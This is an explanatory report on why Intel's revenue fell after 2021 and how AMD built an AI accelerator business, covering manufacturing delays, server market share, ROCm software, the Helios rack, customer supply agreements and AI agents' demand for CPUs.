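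Intel shipped 36% fewer laptop processors and 19% fewer desktop processors in 2022 than in 2021, and blamed weak demand from consumers and schools (Intel, 2022). The average price of a laptop processor rose by 15%, mainly because cheap chips for schools made up a smaller share of those sold. Late in 2022, Intel also offered some customers incentives, partly to get them to buy early. These added about $1.7 billion to fourth-quarter revenue, some of which would otherwise have come in 2023.

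AMD does not seem to have taken many of these sales. Its revenue from PC processors fell 32%, from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $4.7 billion in 2023, while Intel's PC revenue fell 29%. Both companies were selling to customers who had already bought several years' worth of laptops in two years.

Apple's departure was a more permanent loss. In June 2020 Apple announced that it would replace the Intel processors in its Macs with its own Arm-based chips. It sold the first such Macs that November and converted the last model in 2023. Intel has not published how much Apple paid it. Apple was selling a little over 20 million Macs a year, so if each processor sold for $100 to $200, the business would have been worth $2 billion to $4 billion a year.

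Only part of that contributed to the decline after 2021, because many of the Macs sold in 2021 already had Apple's chips. The earlier part limited Intel's growth instead. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Q4 2021* calls the 1% rise in Intel's PC revenue that year surprisingly low during a PC boom. Apple had also been the main customer for Intel's smartphone modems, a business that Intel left in 2019. The "other" part of Intel's PC segment, which included modems, shrank by $1.3 billion in 2021 and another $0.9 billion in 2022.

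### The 10- and 7-nanometer delays

Apple wanted more performance per watt than Intel's processors offered, and Intel struggled to provide it because of problems that began in its factories. Intel had planned to replace its 14 nm process in about 2016 with a 10 nm one that would fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area. A new generation usually fit about twice as many.

A chip factory uses light to print patterns on silicon. Intel used light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which could not print parallel lines less than about 80 nm apart, measured from center to center, in a single exposure. Intel wanted its finest wires 36 nm apart, so it had to print and etch the pattern in several rounds. Each extra round took time and could introduce a defect or leave one layer slightly out of line with the next. Intel also made several other changes at once, such as using cobalt instead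 of copper in the thinnest wires. For years, so few of the chips worked that Intel could not make them profitably.

TSMC was more cautious. Its 7 nm process, which AMD used for the second generation of EPYC, packed transistors about as densely as Intel's 10 nm process, but its finest wires were 40 nm apart, so it needed fewer rounds of printing. Bob Swan, Intel's chief executive from 2019 to early 2021, later acknowledged that Intel's goal had been too ambitious at a time when progress was getting harder.

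Intel postponed volume production on its 10 nm process first to 2017 and then to 2019. It has since renamed the improved version of the process Intel 7. Its 2025 annual report dates high-volume manufacturing to 2017, but for the first year or more Intel shipped only small numbers of a two-core laptop chip. It shipped 10 nm laptop processors in quantity in 2019 and its first 10 nm server processors in April 2021, almost two years after AMD's first 7 nm server processors.

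By then Intel had announced another delay. On 23 July 2020 it said that a defect in its next process, 7 nm, had put yields about a year behind plan, and that the first processors made on it would be about six months late. Intel's shares fell 16% the next day. Laptops with these processors went on sale in December 2023. The process is now called Intel 4.

If its supplier falls behind, a fabless company can take its next design to another foundry, as AMD did when GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process. Intel's engineers had designed each new core around the dimensions and electrical properties of a particular Intel process, so a delay to the process also delayed the core. Until 2021, Intel's mainstream desktop processors used versions of a core from 2015. Intel raised clock speeds and added cores to keep up, which made the chips hotter and larger. The larger chips took up so much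 of Intel's 14 nm capacity that the company ran short of processors in 2018 and 2019.

Intel's revenue rose during the worst of the delays, from $55 billion in 2015 to $79 billion in 2021. Cloud companies were expanding, the pandemic then increased demand, and AMD could not have supplied the whole market. The delays therefore don't explain why sales fell when they did, but they probably explain why Intel was so vulnerable once customers could be selective. Intel listed "product execution delays" among the reasons for its lower data-center revenue in 2022.

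Intel has since become less dependent on its own processes. It now builds many processors from several dies, which it calls tiles, and buys some of the tiles from TSMC. Intel said in its 2025 report that this let it sell top-performing products when it had no comparable process of its own.

### Servers

Intel's data-center revenue fell by 39% between 2021 and 2023, more than its PC revenue. The company publishes yearly changes in the number of server processors it ships and in their average price:

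| | Units | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −16% | −5% |
| 2023 | −37% | +20% |
| 2024 | −8% | +11% |
| 2025 | +9% | −4% |

Multiplying these figures together gives a fall of about 47% in the number of server processors Intel shipped from 2021 to 2025, and a rise of about 21% in their average price. The average price rose because sales shifted to processors with more cores, so the total computing power Intel sold fell less than the number of chips did.

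AMD's gains explain part of the decline. Its share of x86 server processors rose from roughly 10% in 2021 to 28% in 2025, so Intel's fell from about 90% to 72%. In a market of constant size, that would have reduced Intel's shipments by 20%. They fell by 47%, so the total number of x86 server processors sold must have shrunk by about a third. This estimate is rough, because Intel and Mercury Research may not count the same chips, but revenue figures also suggest that AMD's gains account for only part of Intel's losses. AMD's data-center revenue rose by $2.8 billion between 2021 and 2023, about a third of what Intel lost.

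Customers bought fewer chips, partly because they could replace several old servers with one that had more cores, and partly because many had overstocked. Intel attributed its lower data-center sales in late 2023 to a smaller market, excess inventory and competition from AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel posts mixed financial report, demonstrates growth but 2023 revenues are down*.

Cloud companies' own Arm processors also took business from both x86 suppliers. Amazon introduced its Graviton chip in 2018, and Microsoft and Google followed with Cobalt and Axion. Amazon said in December 2024 that Graviton made up more than half of the processor capacity it had installed in the previous two years. These chips don't appear in figures for x86 market share, so Intel's share of all server processors fell further than its share of x86. Intel doesn't estimate how much revenue it lost this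 way.

Finally, from 2023 on, Intel's CPUs competed with AI systems for data-center budgets. Intel says in its 2025 report that customers gave priority to GPU systems, "often at the expense of CPU investment". This later reversed as AI systems began to need more CPUs, and in late 2025 Intel could not make enough to meet demand.

### Gaudi and the AI accelerator boom

Intel had sold few AI accelerators before the boom, so missing the boom caused little of the fall in revenue, apart from this pressure on customers' budgets. But it left Intel without a fast-growing product to make up for the sales it was losing. Constellation Research's *Intel's Q4 strong amid PC rebound, outlook light*, written in early 2024, said Intel had "largely missed the GPU wave".

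Intel tried to enter the AI chip market by buying Nervana in 2016, but it dropped Nervana's designs after paying about $2 billion for another AI chip company, Habana Labs, in 2019. Habana's accelerator, Gaudi, was a non-GPU chip built for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in neural networks. Intel was also developing a large GPU, Ponte Vecchio, mainly for supercomputers. Most AI developers wrote their programs for Nvidia's GPUs with Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving to Intel meant adapting them to one of two quite different designs. They had little reason to do that work when Intel had already abandoned one line of accelerators.

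In 2024 Intel aimed for $500 million in revenue from Gaudi. That October, its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said it would miss the target because customers were slow to move from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and found the software hard to use. Intel recorded $922 million of charges on its Gaudi inventory that year.

Even $500 million of Gaudi sales would have added less than 1% to Intel's revenue. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $115 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Intel then dropped plans to sell Falcon Shores, the intended successor to Gaudi, and turned to Crescent Island, a GPU designed for running trained models, and a later GPU called Jaguar Shores.

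### The foundry plan

Gelsinger, a former Intel engineer, had replaced Swan in February 2021. A month later he announced a plan called IDM 2.0 (an IDM, or "integrated device manufacturer", designs and makes its own chips). Intel would continue to make most of its products, buy more from outside foundries, and manufacture chips for other companies. It promised five new manufacturing processes in four years, and planned factories in Ohio for more than $20 billion and in Germany for an initial €17 billion. Constellation Research reports that Gelsinger wanted Intel to be the second-largest external foundry by 2030.

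Intel wanted outside customers mostly because of its fixed costs. Developing a process and equipping a factory costs about the same whether the factory is full or half empty, and the cost grows with each generation. Intel says its own products no longer provide enough volume to make the newest processes economical. Outside customers would fill the factories and keep older equipment in use after Intel's own products had moved to newer processes.

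| Year | Foundry operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 5.2 |
| 2023 | 7.1 |
| 2024 | 13.3 |
| 2025 | 10.3 |

These losses add up to $41 billion. They depend on the prices the foundry charges Intel's product groups, which Intel sets at about what it thinks an outside foundry would charge. If Intel doubled those prices, the foundry would make a profit and the product groups a loss, but the company's overall result would not change. The losses are best read as an estimate of how much more Intel spends on manufacturing, including research, than it would pay an outside foundry for the same chips. The 2024 loss also includes $3.3 billion of write-downs and accelerated depreciation, mostly on Intel 7 equipment.

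Intel's foundry attracted few outside customers. Only $307 million of its $17.8 billion in revenue in 2025 came from outside Intel. Critics saw this as evidence that Intel had built factories ahead of demand, and that chip designers were reluctant to entrust their plans to a competitor. In 2024 four former Intel directors called for separating the factories from the design business, much as AMD had done in 2009. Intel has partly conceded the point about demand, saying that it may stop developing its next process, 14A, and those after it if it cannot find a major outside customer.

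Defenders of the plan argue that its results were bound to come late, because a chip company pays for a process years before selling anything made on it. Craig Barrett, a former chief executive, opposed a split because he thought it would distract Intel just as its technology was catching up. Some evidence supports this view. Intel's 18A process, the last of the five, went into high-volume production in late 2025. Intel is also the only company that both develops and mass-produces leading-edge processors in the United States, so customers worried about relying on Taiwan have few alternatives. AMD's example is a weaker argument for a split than it looks, because AMD could leave manufacturing only by relying on a foundry that was doing well. If Intel did the same, the industry would depend even more on TSMC.

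The plan has so far gone better technically than commercially. Intel regained a competitive process, though late, and spent heavily on factories before it had customers for them. However, the shortage at the end of 2025 affected Intel 7, the process whose equipment Intel had written down a year earlier. This shows that owning factories can be valuable when chips are scarce, but also that Intel badly misjudged how much capacity it would need.

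### A new chief executive and new shareholders

Intel's board lost confidence in Gelsinger, who left on 1 December 2024. His successor, Lip-Bu Tan, had run the chip-design software company Cadence and had resigned from Intel's board in August 2024. He took over in March 2025, canceled the German factory and a planned packaging plant in Poland, and slowed construction in Ohio. Intel's spending on plant and equipment fell from $25.1 billion in 2024 to $17.7 billion in 2025. Its workforce, excluding subsidiaries such as Mobileye, shrank from 99,500 to 80,100. The sale of Altera accounted for about 3,000 of that reduction.

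Intel also raised $12.7 billion in 2025 from three new shareholders. None of this counts as revenue.

| Investor | Paid in 2025 ($ billion) | Shares (million) |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 5.7 | 275 |
| SoftBank | 2.0 | 87 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 215 |

Intel valued its whole agreement with the government at $8.9 billion. Of this, $3.2 billion is for a program to make chips for defense, and the government receives up to 159 million more shares as it pays that amount. The government's shares together equaled about 10% of Intel at the time. The government had already promised most of the $8.9 billion as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. Intel gave up shares to receive that money sooner and without having to meet construction milestones.

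SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that controls Arm, paid $23.00 a share. Nvidia paid $23.28 and agreed to develop PC and data-center products with Intel that combine x86 processors with Nvidia's AI technology. Nvidia did not commit to having Intel's foundry make its chips, the commitment the foundry needed most.

The government's terms also make a breakup of Intel more expensive. If Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 241 million Intel shares at $20 each.

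## How did AMD build a business in AI accelerators?

AMD's revenue from data-center GPUs was $555 million in 2023, about 2% of the company's total, according to Visible Alpha's *AMD’s data center unit to benefit from AI-fueled GPU surge* (2025). In 2024, AMD sold just over $5 billion worth of Instinct accelerators, according to The Next Platform. Intel had hoped to sell $500 million worth of its Gaudi accelerators that year but fell short. AMD expects accelerators to bring in more than its server CPUs in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on AMD's November call with analysts.

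### Why AI models need accelerators, and why memory matters

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights or parameters. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Most of the multiplications in a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands at once. A CPU devotes much of its area to running one sequence of instructions quickly, for example by guessing which instruction will come next. A GPU devotes more of its area to arithmetic, which suits AI much better.

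Arithmetic is often not the bottleneck once a model has been through training and is answering requests, a stage known as inference. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the weights from memory, but it does only about two calculations with each one. It can therefore spend most of its time waiting for data. If a model uses all its weights for every token, the speed limit for a single conversation is roughly

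tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model,

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). AMD's MI300X accelerator reads 5,300 GB per second, so it could produce at most 76 tokens per second. Nvidia's H100, its main competitor when it came out, reads 3,350 GB per second and could produce 48.

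Operators can generate more text per chip by handling many conversations at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each conversation needs its own memory for intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to recompute. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, these results take up about 0.33 MB per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens.

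| | Memory | Left after loading the model | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 GB | 10 GB | 3 |
| Two H100s sharing the model | 160 GB | 90 GB | 34 |
| One MI300X | 192 GB | 122 GB | 46 |

It is fairer to compare the MI300X with two H100s, since nobody would run this model for the public on just one H100. A single MI300X still has room for more conversations than two H100s combined. The two H100s have more total bandwidth and would produce each token faster, but the customer has to buy two chips.

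In training, the chip processes many tokens together, so arithmetic speed matters more than in inference, and so do the connections between the thousands of chips working on the same model. AMD was weaker in those connections, and it first won customers mainly for inference.

### From supercomputers to the MI300X

AMD introduced the Instinct name for its accelerators in 2016, but for years its most important customers for these chips were government laboratories. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, uses about 37,000 of AMD's MI250X accelerators. In 2022 it became the first machine to exceed a billion billion calculations per second on the standard test for ranking supercomputers.

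Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models can work with much less precise numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which need less memory and simpler circuits. A good supercomputer chip is therefore not necessarily a good AI chip. But the laboratory contracts gave AMD a reason to develop large GPUs, the software to run them and advanced packaging when it had few commercial customers for any of these.

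| Accelerator | Launch | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X | November 2021 | 128 GB | 3.2 | Two GPU dies in one package |
| MI300X | December 2023 | 192 GB | 5.3 | Eight compute dies stacked on four base dies |
| MI325X | October 2024 | 256 GB | 6.0 | More and faster memory |
| MI355X | June 2025 | 288 GB | 8.0 | 3 nm compute dies and 4-bit arithmetic |
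| MI455X | July 2026 | 432 GB | about 20 | 2 nm compute dies, sold in racks of 72 |

AMD built the MI300X using what it had learned from EPYC about making a large processor out of small dies. The package had room for eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the H100 used five. Each stack is a pile of memory chips placed right next to the processor.

The MI300X also came out at a good time, a year after ChatGPT, when Nvidia could not make enough H100s and large buyers did not want to depend on one supplier. Microsoft and Meta were among the first to use it. AMD initially forecast more than $2 billion of accelerator revenue for 2024 and raised the forecast several times. Actual revenue was $5 billion, about nine times the 2023 figure and nearly a fifth of AMD's total revenue for the year.

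### A slower year, and the export limits on the MI308

AMD has not published a comparable total for 2025. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that analysts expected AMD's data-center GPU revenue to rise 114% to $15 billion in 2026, which implies about $7.0 billion in 2025. On that estimate, revenue grew about 40% in 2025, after increasing ninefold in 2024.

US export controls caused part of the slowdown. AMD had designed the MI308, a less powerful relative of the MI300X, to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the MI308 as well. AMD had chips and purchase commitments that it could not redirect to other customers, and it recorded an $800 million charge in the second quarter.

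Without the charge, AMD would have had an operating profit of about $670 million instead of a loss of $134 million, and an adjusted gross margin of about 54% instead of 43%. AMD (2025) reported that Data Center revenue still grew 14% from a year earlier, to $3.2 billion, because higher EPYC sales more than made up for the lost shipments to China.

AMD sold no MI308s to China in the third quarter, but it later obtained licenses. In the fourth quarter it sold $390 million of the chips there, which helped it beat its forecast. It also reversed about $360 million of the earlier charges because it could sell some of the chips it had written off. This left a net charge of about $440 million for the year.

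AMD lost more than that in sales. In May 2025 it estimated that the limits would reduce its revenue for the year by about $1.5 billion. Subtracting the $390 million leaves roughly $1.1 billion, about 16% of analysts' estimates of its accelerator revenue in 2025. Sales to China then became a minor part of AMD's business, making up only about $100 million of its revenue forecast for the first quarter of 2026.

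Customers were also waiting for the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X. CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs* reports that sales of the series rose sharply in the third quarter of 2025. Cloud buyers included Oracle and smaller firms such as Crusoe, DigitalOcean and Vultr. Instinct revenue reached record highs in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

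AMD reports accelerators and server CPUs together, so outsiders can only estimate upper and lower limits for recent accelerator revenue. Data Center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AMD expects data-center AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, so accelerators presumably made up less than half of the third-quarter total, or under about $4.3 billion. If sales outside data centers stay level, AMD's forecast implies about $12.2 billion of Data Center revenue in the fourth quarter. Accelerators would account for more than half of that, or at least $6.1 billion, which is more than their revenue for all of 2024.

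### CUDA and ROCm

Memory was not enough to win over most of Nvidia's customers, because their software ran on CUDA. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 for writing general-purpose programs for its GPUs. It has since added libraries of tuned code for common operations and tools for finding errors and measuring performance. Researchers learned CUDA as students and shared programs written for it, which gave later researchers a reason to buy Nvidia GPUs.

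AMD's equivalent, ROCm, dates from 2016. Most AI developers do not write GPU code directly. They use a library such as PyTorch, which calls on CUDA or ROCm, so in principle the same model can run on either company's chips. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, are harder to move. AMD offers a programming language very similar to CUDA and a tool that converts most CUDA code to it, but a converted kernel may run slowly. The MI300X handles calculations in groups of 64, while Nvidia's GPUs use groups of 32, so a kernel written for Nvidia's groups can leave part of the AMD chip idle.

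AMD's software was still a serious problem at the end of 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis had spent about five months testing the MI300X for training. The chip's specifications looked better than Nvidia's, but SemiAnalysis found so many bugs in AMD's public software that it needed help from AMD's engineers to get reasonable results.

There are several signs of progress since then:

- AMD released ROCm 7 in autumn 2025, with faster training and inference.
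- The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, have built support for AMD GPUs into the main version, according to Mosaic Reports' *Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2026). Users no longer need a separate version for AMD.
- The AI company Zyphra trained a model, ZAYA1, entirely on MI300X accelerators with AMD's networking and software.
- ROCm 10, which came out in the third quarter of 2026, starts large clusters faster and copes better with failures during long jobs. It also includes a tool that looks for bottlenecks in a customer's program and tries out improvements.
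- Lisa Su said in November 2026 that one Anthropic engineer, using the company's Claude model, had brought up Anthropic's latest model on MI355X racks in a weekend, with strong performance.

Most of this evidence comes from AMD, and some of it is weaker than it sounds. Su also said in February 2026 that eight of the ten leading AI companies used Instinct for production work, but that total would include a company whether it ran 1% of its work on AMD chips or half. ZAYA1 shows that a model can be trained on AMD chips, but at 8.3 billion parameters it is far smaller than the leading models. The weekend at Anthropic is a single case and involved some of the best engineers in the field.

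Still, the gap has probably narrowed a good deal for inference, where a customer runs a limited number of models for a long time and can tune each one. It has narrowed less for people who try out many new ideas and want every program to work the first time. The customers who matter most to AMD's revenue are in the first group. A company that spends $10 billion on accelerators could hire a hundred engineers at $1 million a year to adapt its software, adding only 1% to the bill.

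AI coding tools further reduce the work of switching from CUDA. AMD and Anthropic have agreed to work together for several years on improving Instinct software with Claude. But if Claude can move a model from Nvidia's chips to AMD's in a weekend, it may be able to move the model to Google's or Amazon's chips nearly as quickly. Weaker ties to CUDA would therefore help AMD win customers, but those customers could also leave more easily.

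### Helios

Until 2026 AMD had another disadvantage that better software could not fix. Its fast links connected only the eight accelerators in a server, but from about the end of 2024, when Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, Nvidia sold racks that linked 72. The largest models are spread over many accelerators, which must exchange results at every layer, dozens of times for each token, and a slow exchange keeps all of them waiting. So AMD's chips could compare well with Nvidia's individually and still do worse on the largest jobs.

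Helios is AMD's answer, and the company's first AI system the size of a rack. It contains:

- 72 MI455X accelerators, with about 31 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory between them
- 18 Venice server processors, one for every four accelerators
- AMD's Pensando network cards, and switches that let every accelerator in the rack communicate with every other
- liquid cooling and power equipment

A full Helios rack weighs about three tons. It is wider than a normal server rack and follows a design that Meta published for other companies to use. AMD calls the accelerators in Helios MI450 and the whole family MI400. Customers who cannot fit such a rack into their buildings can buy the MI440X, a related chip for ordinary eight-accelerator servers. A third version, the MI430X, keeps the strong 64-bit arithmetic that supercomputers need.

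Customers also buy racks to save time, since millions of dollars' worth of accelerators may sit idle while someone gets the chips, cables, pumps and software working together. AMD had little experience with this work, so in 2025 it bought ZT Systems, a company that designed and built servers for large data centers. It kept the designers and sold the factories to Sanmina, a contract manufacturer. AMD left the factories' results out of its reported revenue while it looked for a buyer, so the purchase did not inflate its sales as buying Xilinx had.

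Selling racks raises AMD's revenue per accelerator because the buyer also pays AMD for other parts of the rack. AMD doesn't publish prices, but S&P Global reported an average analyst estimate of about $30,900 for an accelerator in the MI400 family. At that price, the 72 accelerators in a rack would bring in $2.2 million. If the 18 processors cost $10,000 each, they would add $180,000, or 8%. Network cards and switches would add more.

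AMD's revenue also depends on who builds the rack. When a server maker such as Dell or HPE sells a Helios system, AMD records revenue only for the parts it supplied. When AMD sells a complete rack, its revenue also includes cooling equipment and other parts bought from other companies. Those parts can add a lot to revenue but little to profit. Higher memory prices could have a similar effect if AMD passes them on to customers. StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of AMD's August call, lists the changing cost of high-bandwidth memory as a risk to profit margins on AI products.

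According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), Helios delivers up to 30% more inference tokens per dollar than competing systems. This is the manufacturer's best case, and each customer's result depends on the model it runs and the discount it negotiates.

AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Kovar reports that Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as the first customers with working Helios racks, and said these companies were running their latest models on the racks. Some of this use was probably still preparation, since the Korean news site iNews24 cites a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems (박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*). Su said production was at an early stage and would increase greatly in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were also due to start shipping. AMD's forecast therefore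 relies on a product it had sold in volume for only a few months.

### The supply agreements

AMD could plan for such a rapid increase because its largest customers had announced what they intended to buy well in advance. They mostly give quantities in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power the equipment will need, rather than in numbers of chips. This is because power is often harder to obtain than chips, and a multi-year agreement will cover accelerators that AMD has not yet designed.

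| Customer | Announced | Quantity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | First 1 GW from the second half of 2026 |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 MI450-series accelerators at first | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 GW | First 1 GW from the second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First racks running in the third quarter of 2026 |
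| Microsoft | Summer 2026 | No figure announced | First racks running in the third quarter of 2026 |

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together account for up to 14 GW of accelerators. This total may include some of Oracle's accelerators, since Oracle rents computing power to AI companies, including OpenAI. AMD, Cisco and the Saudi company HUMAIN also plan a joint venture to provide 1 GW of AI infrastructure by 2030.

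These agreements are firmer than an announcement of collaboration, but they are not orders for the full 14 GW. Anthropic's figure is explicitly a maximum, and OpenAI and Meta will take their later gigawatts over several years, during which their plans or finances could change. AMD gave OpenAI and Meta warrants to buy its shares as an incentive to follow through. The first deliveries began on time, and AMD now expects customers to deploy about 3 GW in 2027.

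### What a gigawatt is worth to AMD

Su said that the OpenAI partnership could bring AMD more than $100 billion over the next few years. Dividing $100 billion by 6 GW gives $16.7 billion per gigawatt. This estimate may be too high, because when AMD announced the deal it attributed the $100 billion partly to other customers that the deal would help to attract. It may also be too low, because Su said "more than" $100 billion.

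A second estimate starts from the price of an accelerator:

revenue per gigawatt = 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ kilowatts per accelerator × price per accelerator.

The power figure has to include each accelerator's share of processors, networking and cooling. Around 3 kilowatts is a reasonable guess for this generation. With S&P Global's average price, the result is about $10 billion:

| Power per accelerator | Accelerators per gigawatt | Revenue from accelerators |
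|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kW | 400,000 | $12.4 billion |
| 3.0 kW | 333,000 | $10.3 billion |
| 3.5 kW | 286,000 | $8.8 billion |

AMD would earn somewhat more than this because the table leaves out the CPUs and network equipment. A range of $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt seems reasonable, and I think the lower half is more likely for the first Helios racks.

 The later gigawatts could be worth more if newer accelerators cost more for the power they use.

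At these rates, 14 GW would bring AMD roughly $140 billion to $230 billion over several years, compared with total revenue of $34.6 billion in 2025. AMD will receive little of that money in 2026. The analysts in S&P Global's March report expected it to ship about 258,000 MI400-family accelerators that year, or less than 0.8 GW at 3 kilowatts each. Those accelerators would bring in about $8.0 billion, a little over half of the $15 billion the analysts expected from all of AMD's data-center GPUs.

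### AMD next to Nvidia

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was nearly 13 times the $8.5 billion that AMD's Data Center segment, which includes server CPUs, had in a quarter that ended a month earlier. Nvidia's revenue from accelerators and the systems built on them was at least 25 times AMD's.

AMD's data-center revenue grew more slowly than Nvidia's, by 97% in a year compared with 110%. Nvidia's total revenue rose by $19.6 billion from one quarter to the next, more than the total revenue AMD expects in the fourth quarter. Helios may change the growth rates, but even $6.1 billion of accelerator sales in that quarter would be less than 6% of the data-center revenue Nvidia has just reported.

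AMD needs only a small part of this market to overtake Intel. Its expected $1.5 billion lead is about 1.4% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for one quarter.

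## Why has AI raised demand for ordinary server processors?

AI has increased sales of ordinary server processors as well as accelerators, and Intel has benefited along with AMD. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue in Intel's Data Center and AI segment, which mainly sells Xeon processors, rose 78% from a year earlier to $7.3 billion. Martin reports this was the segment's fastest growth in 15 years. AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled, according to Kovar.

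### Hosts for accelerators

An accelerator needs a CPU, called the host, to supply it with work, and is idle at times if the host is slow. The host runs the operating system, fetches data from storage and the network, turns text into tokens, decides which users' requests to process together, and tells the accelerator which calculations to start.

This gives buyers a reason to choose expensive CPUs. In AMD's Helios rack, four accelerators share one CPU. At analysts' average price of $30,900 each, the four cost about $124,000. If a slow CPU left them idle 5% of the time, the buyer would waste about $6,000 of that, so a faster CPU could be worth a few thousand dollars more.

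AMD can also sell host processors for accelerators it did not design. Kovar reports that OpenAI chose AMD's Turin processors to host its first custom accelerators.

Host CPUs are only a small part of the server market by number of chips, though. *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026) puts AMD's shipments of data-center GPUs at 159,000 in the second quarter of 2026. At four GPUs per host CPU, they needed about 40,000 CPUs. *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026) puts AMD and Intel's combined server CPU shipments that quarter at 7.83 million. Nvidia sells many more accelerators than AMD, but its largest systems use its own CPUs. Even if the industry installed two million accelerators a quarter, all with AMD or Intel hosts, they would need 500,000 CPUs at this ratio, or about 6% of what the two companies now ship.

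### Tools for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running code or searching a database, and passes the results back to the model. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug:

| Step | Chip that does most of the work |
|---|---|
| Start an isolated environment and copy the developer's code into it | CPU |
| Read the request and decide which files to search | Accelerator |
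| Search the files | CPU |
| Read the results and write a correction | Accelerator |
| Apply the correction and run the program's tests | CPU |
| Read the error message from a failed test and write a second correction | Accelerator |
| Run the tests again and save the corrected code | CPU |

An AI agent's model still needs accelerators such as GPUs, but its tools run better on CPUs, because searching files, running tests and operating a web browser involve long sequences of different instructions. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, writes that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, which is true only of the tools.

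How agents' time is divided varies a lot. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents that used two models, Haiku and GLM. The models' own work took 40–45% of the time spent on each task, starting the agent and its environment took 31–48%, and running tools took 13–24%. Software tests made up 73% of the time spent on command-line tools with Haiku and 45% with GLM.

Other kinds of agents can need much more CPU time, or much less. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) tested ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, on two computers. With large molecules, calculating their three-dimensional shapes on the CPU took 85% of the total time on one machine and 88% on the other. Toolformer makes lighter use of tools, and its model took 88% of the time on the machine with the slower GPU and 77% on the one with the faster GPU. A faster GPU shortens only the model's part of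 the job, so slow CPUs become more of a problem as accelerators improve.

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that web-search agents mostly wait for remote services. They therefore need little CPU time on their own server, but the search company's servers are working while they wait.

These percentages don't directly show how many CPUs a data center needs, because an accelerator can serve other agents while one agent runs its tools. A rough formula is

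CPU cores per accelerator = agents using the model at once × (time on tools ÷ time on the model) × cores per tool.

One MI455X accelerator running a 70-billion-parameter model has enough memory left for about 138 conversations of 8,000 tokens. In *AgentCgroup*, agents spent about 20–35% of their time on tools, excluding start-up, so while 138 agents used the model, another 34 to 74 would be running tools. *AgentLens* (2026) found that a running tool kept about one core busy in two common agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, so the accelerator would need 34 to 74 cores for tools. If starting each agent also kept a core busy, the total would be about 170 to 210 cores.

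A Venice processor has up to 256 cores, and a Helios rack already has one as the host for every four accelerators. Adding the cores for agents brings the total to roughly 0.4 to 1.1 processors per accelerator. Only the high end of that range matches industry talk of one CPU per accelerator. The actual number could be lower, because start-up often involves waiting for a disk rather than using a core, and long conversations would leave room for fewer agents on each accelerator.

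If the ratio changed from one CPU for every four accelerators to one for each, two million accelerators a quarter would need two million CPUs instead of 500,000. AMD has prepared for such demand with Helion, a rack design that holds up to 144 Venice processors and no accelerators. But Peddie reports that the number of GPUs per CPU in cloud inference rose in the third quarter, as cloud companies bought more CPUs but added accelerators even faster.

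### Training by trial and error

AI companies also need CPUs to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. For a programming task, each attempt needs its own copy of the code and CPU time to run the tests.

If a company trained a model on 1,000 tasks at a time and made 16 attempts at each, it would need 16,000 environments, which would fill 63 Venice processors at one core each. Some tests take much longer than others, and accelerators may sit idle until the slowest finish, so it can make sense to buy more CPU capacity than the average attempt needs. AI companies seldom publish the size of these training runs, so their contribution to CPU sales is hard to estimate.

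### How much of the growth came from more chips

AMD's server revenue grew 73% in the second quarter of 2026, to $3.9 billion, according to Sharma. AMD had expected growth of more than 80% in the second half of the year and exceeded that in the third quarter. Intel's Data Center and AI revenue grew 59% in the second quarter (Intel, 2026) and 78% in the third.

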